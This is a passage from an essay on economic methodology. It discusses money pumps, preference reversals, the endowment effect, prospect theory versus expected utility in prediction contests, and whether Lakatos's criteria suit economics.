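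Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made subjects whose prices and choices conflicted go through cycles of trades that lost them money. Subjects who faced the same bets again after each loss quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided these losses on new pairs of bets.

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes two follow-ups. In 2003 Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the learning carried over to hypothetical bets whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren taught subjects about money pumps with made-up examples, so nobody lost money, and found the same effects. Explaining money pumps to people therefore seems to work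 about as well as making them lose money to one.

What the subjects learned is less clear. In the 2003 study they mainly lowered their prices for the $ bet, and in 2007 they also lowered their prices for other low-probability bets. Someone who has only learned to ask less for such bets will reverse her preferences less often, whether or not her preferences are coherent. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had traced only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences. If that holds for these subjects too, the pumps had few intransitive preferences to correct, and mostly corrected a mismatch between prices and choices.

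Loomes and colleagues doubt that ordinary life offers many such lessons. Shoppers seldom suffer an obvious loss within minutes of the action that caused it. Outside the laboratory, transparent money pumps are mostly confidence tricks. People probably avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

### Trading experience and the endowment effect

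People might still become coherent through long practice in ordinary markets. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, tested this on the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more highly once one owns it. At a sports-card show he gave each participant one of two baseball souvenirs of similar value and offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, the exchange rates for the two souvenirs should average 50%, however popular each souvenir is. For example, if 70% of people prefer the first, 30% of those who receive it will swap, as will 70% of those who receive the second, for an average of 50%.

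Professional dealers swapped about 45% of the time and ordinary visitors about 23%. List found no significant endowment effect among people who made six or more trades a month. Trading may remove the effect, or people without the effect may trade more. To separate these explanations, List brought participants back for four sessions a week apart. The effect declined but did not disappear, and he concluded that experience itself plays a significant role.

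In 2004 List repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars. Sports-card traders showed less of an endowment effect here too, but only if they made eleven or more trades a month. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, found it odd that people would need so much experience trading sports cards before they would swap a mug for chocolate. They suggested that inexperienced people know what they like but overestimate the costs and risks of trading, and so avoid the trades that would show them they are wrong.

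Engelmann and Hollard recruited 74 participants, mostly economics students, in Martinique for three rounds of trading in everyday goods such as coffee and rice. Trade was free in half of the sessions. In the others it was forced, because anyone who finished a round with the type of good they had started with had to hand it back. Each participant then received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper, and could exchange it for the other in private. On average, 32% made the exchange after free trade and 46% after forced trade.

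The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Participants who were forced to trade may also have inferred that the experimenters wanted them to trade, as Engelmann and Hollard acknowledge. If the result holds up, it explains why List's traders needed so long, since people who are free to decline a trade rarely get the experience that would change their minds. A money pump would not change their minds either, because someone who won't swap in either direction cannot lose anything to a trader and only misses possible gains.

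### Mistakes that cost nothing

Even people who do trade often receive no sign that they have made a mistake. Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a woman who bids £6 for it in an auction where all the winners pay the same market price. If the price is £5, she loses £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £3, she gains £1 despite her mistake. If it is £7, she buys nothing. She loses money only when the price is between £4 and £6.

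Loomes and colleagues use the term "market discipline" for the correction of costly errors. They show that after enough rounds it should make the market price match the preferences of the trader who sets it, but many other traders may still name prices that don't match their own preferences. An economist who sees only market prices could therefore conclude that everyone had become coherent when most people had not.

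Bids and asking prices can also converge for reasons other than learning. In 2001 Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler auctioned coffee mugs repeatedly in groups of ten. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their asking prices, so the gap between the two shrank. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set the market price, bids fell, asking prices rose and the gap widened. The participants seem to have moved towards the last price they saw, which in the first design looks just like learning.

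To avoid this bias, Loomes and colleagues let the median bid or asking price set the market price. Their 175 students traded a $ bet (a 19% chance of £18) and a P bet (an 81% chance of £4). Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose between the bets. By the sixth round, the gap between market prices in selling and buying auctions was no longer significantly different from zero. Preference reversals, however, were as common as before:

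| | Selling, round 1 | Selling, round 6 | Buying, round 1 | Buying, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose P, priced $ higher | 49 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Chose $, priced P higher | 10 | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| Share of all students | 34% | 35% | 28% | 30% |

The students clearly learned something in six rounds, since most of the gap between buying and selling prices closed, but their prices still did not agree with their choices. This weakens the reply a defender of Plott's hypothesis could make, that six rounds are too few because List's dealers had traded for years.

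### How incoherent agents escape exploitation

An agent can also escape a money pump by thinking ahead. Take the earlier agent who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay $1 for each swap. Suppose the trader leaves for good as soon as she refuses an offer. She can see that if she holds C, she will pay to exchange it for A. So when she holds B, she refuses C, because accepting it would leave her with A, which she likes less than B. She has paid $1 for something she prefers to A, and her preferences are still cyclic.

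The trader can defeat this strategy by returning for all three rounds even if she refuses an offer. In the last round she will pay to swap whatever she holds. If she holds B in the second round, she can swap twice and finish with A, or refuse once and finish with C. She would pay $1 to have A instead of C, so she swaps. The same reasoning leads her to accept the first offer, and she ends with A and $3 less. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) discusses other pumps in which looking ahead causes the loss. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses pumps that work on agents with foresight to defend coherence as a requirement of rationality. To predict how people will behave, one would also need to know how often they meet such a well-informed and persistent trader.

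Simple rules offer protection too. Our agent could refuse any swap that would return her to something she owned earlier, when she had more money. She would make the first two trades and refuse the third, so no trader could take her round the full cycle. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, proved a much more general result. They defined invulnerability to money pumps and a further requirement, maximal opportunism, which roughly means that the agent doesn't pass up available gains. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while violating all the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a consistent ranking of options and the sure-thing principle (a close relative of independence), they had to add two more conditions to maximal opportunism.

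Competition between traders protects even an agent who takes no precautions. In Laibson's example, a man who believes an apple will save his life would pay $10 million for one, but he pays the same price as everybody else because many farmers sell apples. If he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, his mistake becomes very expensive.

Laibson applies the same reasoning to a consumer who keeps changing her mind. She has food for three days. On day 1 she ranks plans by

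ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats each day. She cares equally about days 2 and 3, and wrongly expects to go on doing so. When day 2 arrives, she ranks what is left by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. She starts with 3, 2 and 1 units.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own food | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One trader: after day 1's trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| One trader: after day 2's trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
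| Competing traders: after day 1's trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Competing traders: after day 2's trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The lone trader offers plans she considers just as good as what she has, and she ends up with less food for every day. When traders compete, they give her better terms, and she finishes where she began. She has reversed her plan without losing anything, so she has no reason to become more consistent.

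Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns. Consumers in their model may hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value of today's meal does not depend on yesterday's. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* presents an alternative condition that gives similar protection. In an earlier version of the theorem, published under the same title as the 2007 paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that a ruinous series of trades becomes plausible when trading is costly, but only for people who misjudge what they will do later. These results concern preferences that change over time and do not cover someone whose preferences are cyclic at a single moment.

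The theorem makes the rarity of money pumps weaker evidence that incoherence is rare, since a competitive market would have no pumps even if everyone's preferences were inconsistent over time. Competitive trade can still leave people worse off. If the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, trade again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. This is not a money pump, because she has not lost food on every day, but by her preferences on any of the three days she would have done better to keep what she had.

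### People who go on losing

Consumers can also make expensive mistakes for years without going bankrupt or finding out. Laibson cites a survey in which only 3% of printer buyers said they knew the cost of ink per page when they bought the printer. He priced one printer at $30 and the ink for four years of regular use at $2,400.

Laibson and Xavier Gabaix built a model of why competitors do not stop this. Suppose a bank account costs $50 a year to provide, and half of the customers don't foresee $60 in extra fees. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $20, at which the bank breaks even. Customers who overlook the fees pay $80, while those who know about them pay $20 and go to, say, $10 worth of trouble to avoid them. If a rival explains the fees and offers a $50 account without them, the customers it educates will stay with their bank and avoid the fees, so the rival gains nothing.

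These customers have a false belief about fees, which is different from having incoherent preferences. Borrowers in credit markets are closer to the consumer who changes her mind. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* models borrowers who wrongly expect to repay quickly, and so underestimate the cost of credit and borrow too much. In the model, they end up distinctly worse off than borrowers who foresee their own impatience, and a lender who profits from their mistake has little reason to warn them.

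### Instability, teaching and the separate axioms

One reason Hausman gives for thinking that expected utility theory might still be a good approximation to how people choose is that irrational behaviour can be costly. Departures from the theory may therefore be too unstable for any rival general theory to describe them for long. This argument requires people to bear the costs of their own mistakes. They did in Chu and Chu's experiment, but preference reversals were quite stable when Loomes and colleagues let students trade without a money pump to exploit their inconsistencies.

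Hausman's other reason is that people can learn the theory and follow it. He credits economists' arguments with much of the popularity of index funds, which hold a whole market instead of trying to pick winners, and he cites evidence that economics students come to conform more closely to utility theory. Cherry and Shogren's made-up examples worked similarly. But teaching changes only people who accept an axiom as good advice, as Savage did with the independence axiom and Allais did not.

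Transitivity is under the most pressure, because a determined trader can inflict a sure loss on someone with cyclic preferences, and people learn quickly when that happens to them. The evidence for independence is much less favourable. Sugden recalls that he and his colleagues tested the discovered preference hypothesis around 2000 and often found violations of expected utility theory even after repeated practice for real money. These experiments have put hardly any pressure on completeness, since a person who cannot rank two options can keep the one she has.

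Experience can also remove one anomaly but leave another among people in the same trade. Professional sports-card dealers showed little or no endowment effect, but List found in 2002 that dealers were still prone to the "more is less" effect. In this effect, people who see only one of two sets of cards pay less for the larger set, which has the same cards plus some poorer ones.

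## Behavioural economics as a rival and the contests of prediction

Lakatos's method requires comparing a research programme with a rival, but the rival Latsis preferred was still young in 1972, and most later appraisers made no comparison. Behavioural economics, which builds psychological findings about actual choice into economic models, eventually made a proper comparison possible. Its best-known theory makes definite predictions about the same gambles as expected utility theory, so researchers can ask people about those gambles and see which theory better predicts their answers.

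### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they own now, instead of their total wealth. They are loss averse, which means that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. They also weight probabilities, typically giving small chances too much weight and large chances too little. A common form of the value function is

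v(z) = z^α for gains (z ≥ 0),

v(z) = −λ(−z)^α for losses (z < 0).

With α below 1, each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Loss aversion is λ. If λ = 2 and we ignore curvature and weighting, someone will risk $10 on a coin toss only if she could win at least $20. One popular weighting function is

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower γ means people are less sensitive to differences between middling probabilities, and changing δ raises or lowers all the weights.

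*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) describes a gamble from an experiment that Adrian Bruhin and colleagues ran in Zurich in 2003. It pays 20 Swiss francs with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 19 francs. The 179 participants' certainty equivalents, the sure sums they considered as good as the gamble, averaged 15.16 francs.

In a separate Zurich experiment in 2006, Bruhin's team estimated α = 0.90, γ = 0.43 and δ = 0.86 for 78% of participants. With these numbers the weight of a 95% chance is only about 0.75, and the certainty equivalent is

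20 × 0.75^(1/0.90) ≈ 14.6 francs.

The other 22% weighted probabilities almost correctly, and their parameters give 18.7 francs. The average over both groups is about 15.5 francs, close to what the 2003 participants said.

An expected-utility maximizer with α = 0.90 would ask for 18.9 francs. Lowering α to 0.185 would reduce her price to 15.16 francs, but she would then value a 5% chance of 20 francs at almost nothing. Under prospect theory with the majority's parameters, that chance is worth about 3.3 francs, more than three times its expected payoff. The theory can therefore describe someone who is cautious about likely gains but also buys lottery tickets.

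Probability weighting also makes room for the Allais choices. In the 1992 version, the weight on a middle prize is the weight of getting at least that prize minus the weight of getting something better. Option B offers a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million, so its $1 million gets the weight w(0.99) − w(0.10). If we set v(0) = 0, a player can prefer both A to B and D to C only if

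1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

Going from a 99% chance to certainty must count for more than going from 10% to 11%. With the Zurich majority's parameters, the first step counts for 0.139 and the second for 0.009. Whether a particular player makes both choices also depends on how much more she values $5 million than $1 million.

Cumulative prospect theory drops the independence axiom. As long as the reference point stays fixed, it keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity. It also satisfies first-order stochastic dominance, which requires people to value a gamble more highly when its prizes or its chances improve. The agent still attaches a number to each option and picks the option with the highest number. But if a new description of the same outcomes moves the reference point, her ranking can change, and then no utility function over final outcomes represents her choices.

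### Did behavioural economics replace the core?

Ostapiuk's *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* contrasts writers who think economics has changed profoundly, such as David Colander and John Davis, with others who regard behavioural economics as merely an extension of neoclassical economics. Ostapiuk sides with the second group because optimization, equilibrium and the explanation of social outcomes by individual behaviour remain.

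Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer made a related complaint in 2010. They argued that prospect theory requires even more calculation than expected utility theory, since a decision-maker must transform every probability before she multiplies and adds, so taken literally it is a poor account of how people with limited computing ability decide.

Whether behavioural theories abandon the hard core of rational-choice economics depends on how that core is defined. Prospect theory is a rival to expected utility theory because it drops the independence axiom, but with a fixed reference point it fits within Weintraub's looser neoclassical core as a revision to the protective belt. If the reference point shifts with the wording of a question, the theory no longer fits, because the agent has no settled preferences over outcomes. Theories that drop utility maximization altogether, as Simon wanted, are rivals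 under either definition.

Kahneman and Tversky themselves did not challenge expected utility as a normative theory. They called departures from it "normatively unacceptable" in a paragraph that Sugden finds out of keeping with the rest of their 1979 paper. He suspects that they were making a tactical concession, either to a referee or to critics they hoped to convert. Kahneman took a weaker position in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought that people often know which of their conflicting choices better expresses their "true self", but that sometimes they have no answer. People are left dumbfounded when they answer one way if a problem counts lives saved and another way if it counts lives lost, and Kahneman concluded that completeness fails.

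### The first contests

In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer compared expected utility with its rivals on 23 sets of experimental data. Each participant had answered several related questions, and each theory permits only some combinations of answers. In Allais's problem, for example, expected utility permits only A with C or B with D. Harless and Camerer allowed for random errors and penalized a theory for each extra combination it permitted. Expected utility did well when the two gambles in a pair could lead to the same prizes and badly otherwise. Prospect theory was among the best choices for readers willing to give up some simplicity for a better fit, and expected utility was among the best for those who wanted more simplicity.

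In a study published the same year, John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people answer 100 questions twice. They fitted expected utility and a range of alternatives to each person's answers separately. For about 39% of participants, no alternative did significantly better than expected utility. Hey and Orme suggested that economists might do well to study the errors instead of inventing more theories.

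Both studies penalized flexibility but scored the theories on the same choices used to fit them. In 2015 Ido Erev and colleagues ran a stricter contest, in which researchers submitted their models before seeing the choices they had to predict. The leading entries were variants of the organizers' model, BEAST, which has no probability-weighting function. It assumes people combine an estimate of each gamble's expected value with a few outcomes they imagine, so it is closer to Simon's idea of rationality than prospect theory is.

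Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to obey particular theories, so a computer searched for the best utility function instead of an economist picking a formula. Even the best version of expected utility predicted choices less well than a version with a learned weighting function. A network that could value each gamble differently depending on the other did better still. This result also counts against prospect theory, which assigns a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is.

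### Completeness

A theory's raw error is hard to interpret, because people disagree about the same gamble and nobody could predict each answer exactly. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan therefore proposed a measure they call completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). It is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

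The baseline is a crude forecast that any sensible theory should beat. Einsiedler uses the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes as the baseline and estimates the lowest achievable error from the average answer to each gamble. The table applies this method to the 25 gambles over gains in the 2003 Zurich experiment. The last column recalculates completeness with expected value as the baseline. Disappointment aversion, which Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, gives extra weight to results worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent.

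| Forecast | Free parameters | Mean squared error | Completeness (midpoint baseline) | Completeness (expected-value baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | 133.69 | 0 | – |
| Expected value | 0 | 98.19 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 89.31 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 88.64 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 63.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average answer | – | 61.70 | 1 | 1 |

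Prospect theory's mean squared error is 29% lower than expected utility's. The typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) falls from about 9.5 francs to 8.0, and the lowest achievable is 7.9. Expected utility looks respectable or poor depending on the baseline, so a completeness score means little unless we know which baseline was used.

Prospect theory's advantage is smaller on average elsewhere. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) used certainty equivalents from 44 groups of subjects to compare the theories with a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. When they fitted and tested each theory within the same group, expected utility's error averaged 1.21 times the random forest's and prospect theory's 1.06 times, so prospect theory cut the error by roughly an eighth. A version of prospect theory with only the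 parameter γ averaged 1.12 times, and expected utility also has one free parameter in this study, so prospect theory's advantage does not come only from having more parameters.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict a second group. They divided the model's prediction error by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted to the second group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest did worse mainly when the second group had faced different gambles. Among groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well.

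### Restrictiveness

A theory can be nearly complete because it could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this with made-up people. They draw random sets of certainty equivalents that lie between the two prizes and respect dominance, fit the theory to each set, and calculate

restrictiveness = theory's average error / baseline's average error.

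A score of 0 means that the theory can imitate any such made-up behaviour, and 1 means that it fits that behaviour no better than expected value does. Prospect theory scores 0.28 and disappointment aversion 0.47. Prospect theory's three parameters therefore remove almost three-quarters of expected value's error on made-up behaviour, which makes its 95% on real data considerably less impressive.

Selten's measure, which Beatty and Crawford applied to household purchases, depends on how many possible results a theory fits exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can miss how close a theory comes to fitting the results it forbids. If the possible results are points in a square, a theory that permits everything above the diagonal and a theory that permits every second cell of a fine grid each permit half the square. But every point the grid theory forbids is right next to one it permits,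 so its restrictiveness is only 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the diagonal theory.

Prospect theory's low restrictiveness score is also partly due to the simplicity of two-prize gambles. Its restrictiveness is 0.57 on gambles with three possible prizes and 0.83 on gambles with six. Adding the theory's parameter γ to a model improves the predictions a lot and makes the model only slightly less restrictive, whereas adding δ improves the predictions only slightly and makes the model much more flexible.

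*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extended the test to AI systems. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 that could write and run code was 99% complete on the Zurich data. Its restrictiveness was only 0.025, so it could have learned almost any rule. Prospect theory without δ predicted nearly as well, with a restrictiveness of 0.58. On the real answers, the agent chose a formula with utility and probability weighting in all ten attempts, although it rarely did so for made-up data. The Zurich data are public, so the model may have seen them, or papers about them, in training, which weakens this result as support for the theory.

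### Parameters fixed in advance

All these completeness scores come from theories whose parameters were first fitted to some of the data. Worrall would credit a theory only with its correct predictions of the remaining data, and even those data come from the same people or the same gambles. Einsiedler sets a harder test by taking the parameters from ranges that earlier studies support, chiefly a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers. The table gives completeness relative to the midpoint baseline, for gains and for losses. A negative score means the theory did worse than guessing the midpoint.

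| Theory | Gains, fitted | Gains, fixed in advance | Losses, fitted | Losses, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.87 | −2.04 |
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 | −0.29 |

On gains, prospect theory still predicts best, but its mean squared error is now only 9% below expected utility's. On losses, every theory fails. Averaged over gains and losses, expected value scores 0.44 and prospect theory 0.17, so a forecaster would have done better by multiplying prizes by probabilities than by using prospect theory.

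Part of this failure comes from the scoring. Einsiedler averages the errors of randomly drawn forecasts, which lowers a theory's score when its parameters are uncertain. A sensible forecaster would average the forecasts before measuring the error. When the parameters for gains come from a wide, uninformed range, a random draw from prospect theory scores −0.50, but the average forecast scores 0.81. The theory also does better when its parameters describe differences between people. Types estimated from two other experiments score 0.70 on gains and 0.63 on losses. The poor result for losses is still evidence of a weakness in the theory, because people became more cautious as the possible losses grew, and the usual power function cannot represent that.

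Einsiedler also scored the dominance requirement on its own. None of 1,000 random sets of certainty equivalents satisfied it exactly, but all were close to a set that did. A forecast drawn at random from those that satisfy dominance scored −1.43, far worse than guessing the midpoint. Dominance is a weaker demand than the axioms of expected utility, but the result shows that a consistency requirement may be of little use in predicting what people will choose.

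### The sceptics

Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder argued in their 2014 book *Risky Curves* that neither expected utility nor its successors predict well outside the data they were fitted to. Estimates of a person's attitude to risk change with the procedure, as Collins and James later found, and a curve fitted in one setting has seldom helped to forecast behaviour in another. Friedman and his colleagues would rather explain choices by people's circumstances. Someone who must repay $1,000 tomorrow and has only $500 may bet it all on a coin toss because keeping the $500 will not save her, whatever her taste for risk. This is close to Latsis's situational determinism, which also explains choices by the options a situation leaves open.

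Einsiedler's results for losses support them. The transfers between groups count against their strongest claim, since prospect theory often predicted new people well. But those people were all stating certainty equivalents for two-prize gambles, and predicting those well does not show that the same parameters would predict which insurance someone buys.

Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object on different grounds in their 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics". They argue that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute the models. In their view, economists want to explain choices and the prices that result, and may use any utility function that helps. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects expected utility because nobody does the sums in their head. It does not answer the contests, which test theories against choices, and Gul's own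 theory was a response to choices like Allais's. Their doubt about relevance has more force against the contests, because none of them tested a forecast of a market price.

### Is the rival progressive?

Prospect theory gets little credit for the Allais choices, because Kahneman and Tversky already knew of such choices when they built it. It has other successes that are use-novel. In 2008 Nicholas Barberis and Ming Huang showed that if investors overweight small probabilities, they will pay too much for shares with a slim chance of an enormous gain. Clifton Green and Byoung-Hyoun Hwang (2012) then found that the more lottery-like newly listed shares rose more on their first day of trading and did worse in the following years.

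Loss aversion has had successes too, though the completeness studies did not test it, because its parameter λ plays no part in gambles over gains and cancels out of the certainty equivalent in gambles with only losses. Better evidence comes from professional golf. A player who wants the lowest total score should try equally hard on every putt, but a loss-averse player who treats par as a reference point will try harder when a miss would mean finishing the hole over par. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer (2011) examined more than 2.5 million putts and found that players holed putts for one under par about two percentage points less often than comparable putts for par.

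There have also been failures. List found that experienced traders showed little of the endowment effect, which economists usually explain by loss aversion. McGranaghan and colleagues found patterns in choices between gambles that no leading theory predicts. Economists may also be tempted to choose the reference point after seeing the data, which would let them explain almost any result, but the explanation would be ad hoc₁. In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin reduced this freedom by proposing that people compare outcomes with what they had recently expected. Experimental tests of their proposal have had mixed results.

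By Lakatos's standards, prospect theory is a progressive rival to expected utility as a description of choice. It contains expected utility as a special case, predicts better in most of the contests, and has led researchers to facts they did not use in building it. The case is strongest for probability weighting and weaker for the reference point. Weintraub's neoclassical core can absorb probability weighting but not a shifting reference point, so the argument for replacing that core depends on the part of prospect theory with weaker support.

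## Why economic methodologists gave up Lakatos's criteria

Calling prospect theory progressive or Becker's programme degenerating assumes that Lakatos's criteria are a good way to judge economic theories. By the early 1990s, most economic methodologists, who study how economists reason and test their theories, no longer thought so.

### The Capri conference

In October 1989 philosophers and economists met for four days on Capri to discuss how well Lakatos's method had worked in economics. Latsis, who had organized the Nafplion meeting in 1974 and had since left academia, sponsored the conference. Mäki, who attended, remembers the atmosphere as that of "a happy funeral".

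*Appraising Economic Theories* (De Marchi and Blaug 1991) collects papers that apply Lakatos's method to subjects ranging from game theory to job search and unemployment. Many of the contributors had doubts about the method, although the publisher's description presents the book as a powerful case for judging economic theories by an explicit philosophy of science. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis report that Marina Bianchi and Hervé Moulin thought the method missed the insights of game theory. Kevin Hoover could not find a fixed set of core assumptions in the new classical macroeconomics. Ian Steedman found the method little help in understanding how economic theories are related.

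Salanti noticed that most methodologists rejected Lakatos's method, while historians of economics went on using it. The methodologists had looked for progressive programmes in economics and had trouble finding any. The historians kept the method because the idea of a research programme helped them pick out a body of theory whose development they could narrate.

Blaug disagreed with the majority. According to Salanti, he separated two of Lakatos's claims. The normative claim is that we should judge a programme by whether its later theories predict more than its earlier ones. The historical claim is that scientists do adopt and drop programmes for this reason. Blaug admitted that the historical claim is largely false of economists, but thought the normative one might still hold.

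This reply is sound, but it means Blaug can no longer use Lakatos's own argument for the normative claim. McGovern (1993), in *A Methodological Analysis of the Development of International Trade Theory*, explains that Lakatos wanted to test theories of scientific rationality against history and prefer the one that makes sense of most of the choices scientists have made. If economists' choices don't fit, Blaug has to rely on the history of physics and assume that the same standard suits economics. Axel Leijonhufvud and Terence Hutchison had already questioned that assumption in 1976.

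### A core without completeness

The economists who drew up lists of core assumptions never agreed on a single list. Hausman's objection to Weintraub's list suggests that careless drafting was not the only reason. Some neoclassical work does without even completeness and transitivity, which look like obvious members of any neoclassical core. In 1974 Andreu Mas-Colell proved that an economy can have a market equilibrium even if consumers' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Apart from some technical conditions, it is enough that each consumer buys a basket and prefers no other basket she can afford.

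For example, suppose Ann wants two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob wants the reverse. They shop together with $12, both goods cost $1 a unit, and they change their basket only if both people gain. They will then buy between four and eight units of cereal and spend the rest on milk. As a household, they cannot rank eight of cereal and four of milk against four of cereal and eight of milk. They aren't indifferent either, because adding a little to one of these baskets would not make them both prefer it. An economist can still predict that if their budget falls to $6, they will buy between two and four units of cereal, and so no more than before.

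Members of a programme are supposed never to give up its core. Some economists use models without completeness and still work within the neoclassical programme, so Hausman concludes that completeness cannot be part of the core. He says the same of transitivity. According to Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, Hausman also points out that Marxian and institutionalist economists accept some of the remaining propositions. A core with few enough propositions to include all neoclassical work may therefore no longer distinguish it from its rivals.

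John Worrall, who developed the method after Lakatos's death, never thought a hard core was permanent. McGovern quotes his remark that a rule against ever abandoning one would give the first programme in any field "an eternal monopoly". But Worrall expected abandoning a core to be an enormous undertaking that might require new mathematics. Economists' treatment of completeness doesn't fit that description, because they dropped it in some models and kept it in others.

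A better reply is to appraise smaller research programmes. In 1984 G. Fulton argued that economists should apply Lakatos's method to individual theories and not to the whole discipline. Completeness and transitivity certainly belong to the core of expected utility theory. But if expected utility theory is appraised on its own, it can no longer be credited with the successes of applied microeconomics, many of which may not require coherent agents.

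### Advances that predict nothing new

Novel facts were rare in the case histories, and Hands took this as evidence against judging theories by them. He argues that economists often make progress in other ways, by finding a new explanation of a familiar fact or by explaining it with fewer assumptions. Judged strictly by novel facts, he says, economics looks almost as bad as it does by Popper's rules. He thinks Lakatos's method fits economics worst where it stays closest to Popper's.

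Hands and Blaug would therefore judge the theory of the consumer differently. Blaug complained that decades of work on weakening the theory's assumptions had added little to what economists could predict about demand. By Hands's standard, this work could still be an advance, because it shows which assumptions a conclusion does not need. For example, Becker predicted nothing new about demand with his random shoppers, but he showed that the law of demand does not depend on rational preferences.

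Lakatos held that we should reject any definition of science that counts the best acknowledged moves in its history as unscientific. His critics can use this rule as a further argument against his own criteria, if economists' most admired achievements are real advances but fail those criteria. Blaug could reply that economists may admire the wrong things, as he said they did with general equilibrium theory. The two sides therefore disagree about whether economists' esteem is evidence of progress, and more case histories won't settle that.

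Even the best-known example, Keynes's theory, remained in dispute. Hands attributed its success more to social factors than to its empirical content. Bruce Caldwell thought some of Keynes's predictions were false. Salanti considers Blaug essentially right about Keynes, at least for the 1930s and 1940s.

Salanti (1994), in *On the Lakatosian apple of discord*, proposes a wider idea of novelty that suits economics better. Facts about society can be new because they did not exist before. Mercury's orbit was drifting long before anyone measured it, but pollution permits have no market price until a government creates a market for them. An economist who forecasts that price correctly has predicted something new in every temporal sense. However, old facts about society can also stop holding, so a theory that fails today may have been right about an earlier economy. Hands mentions the related difficulty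 that a test can change what it measures. For example, if a central bank tests how the money supply affects prices, the test itself may change the prices people expect.

None of this refutes Worrall's point about data used to build a theory. Mäki says many economists think a model gains more support from predicting data that nobody used to build it. It is reasonable to give such predictions extra weight without dismissing every theory that lacks them.

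### Support from ordinary evidence

Popper denied that passing a test gives anyone a reason to believe a theory. Hausman argues that this makes Popper's view inadequate, that Lakatos's views are inadequate for much the same reason, and that doing without such reasons would transform both science and engineering for the worse. Suppose fifty countries have raised their tobacco taxes and cigarette sales have fallen in nearly all of them. A finance minister in another country has good grounds to expect the same result. By Lakatos's criteria, though, the fiftieth case added very little, because a fall in sales was no longer a novel fact.

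McGovern quotes Lakatos as saying that science would be a mere game without some "inductive principle" connecting successful predictions with truth. Lakatos proposed to assume such a principle, but Mäki complains that he never analysed the connection, so his followers could not explain why a progressive programme should be closer to the truth than a degenerating one.

Hands thinks this gap is very important for economic methodology, because economists nearly always have to choose between two theories that have both failed some test, or between a bold theory that failed and a modest one that passed. To choose sensibly, they need to know which theory is closer to the truth, and Popper admitted that he had failed to define closeness to the truth. But economists can directly measure how close a theory's predictions are to the observed results. In the contests between expected utility and prospect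 theory, they compared the sizes of the theories' errors without needing a general account of truth.

### Waiting for a revival

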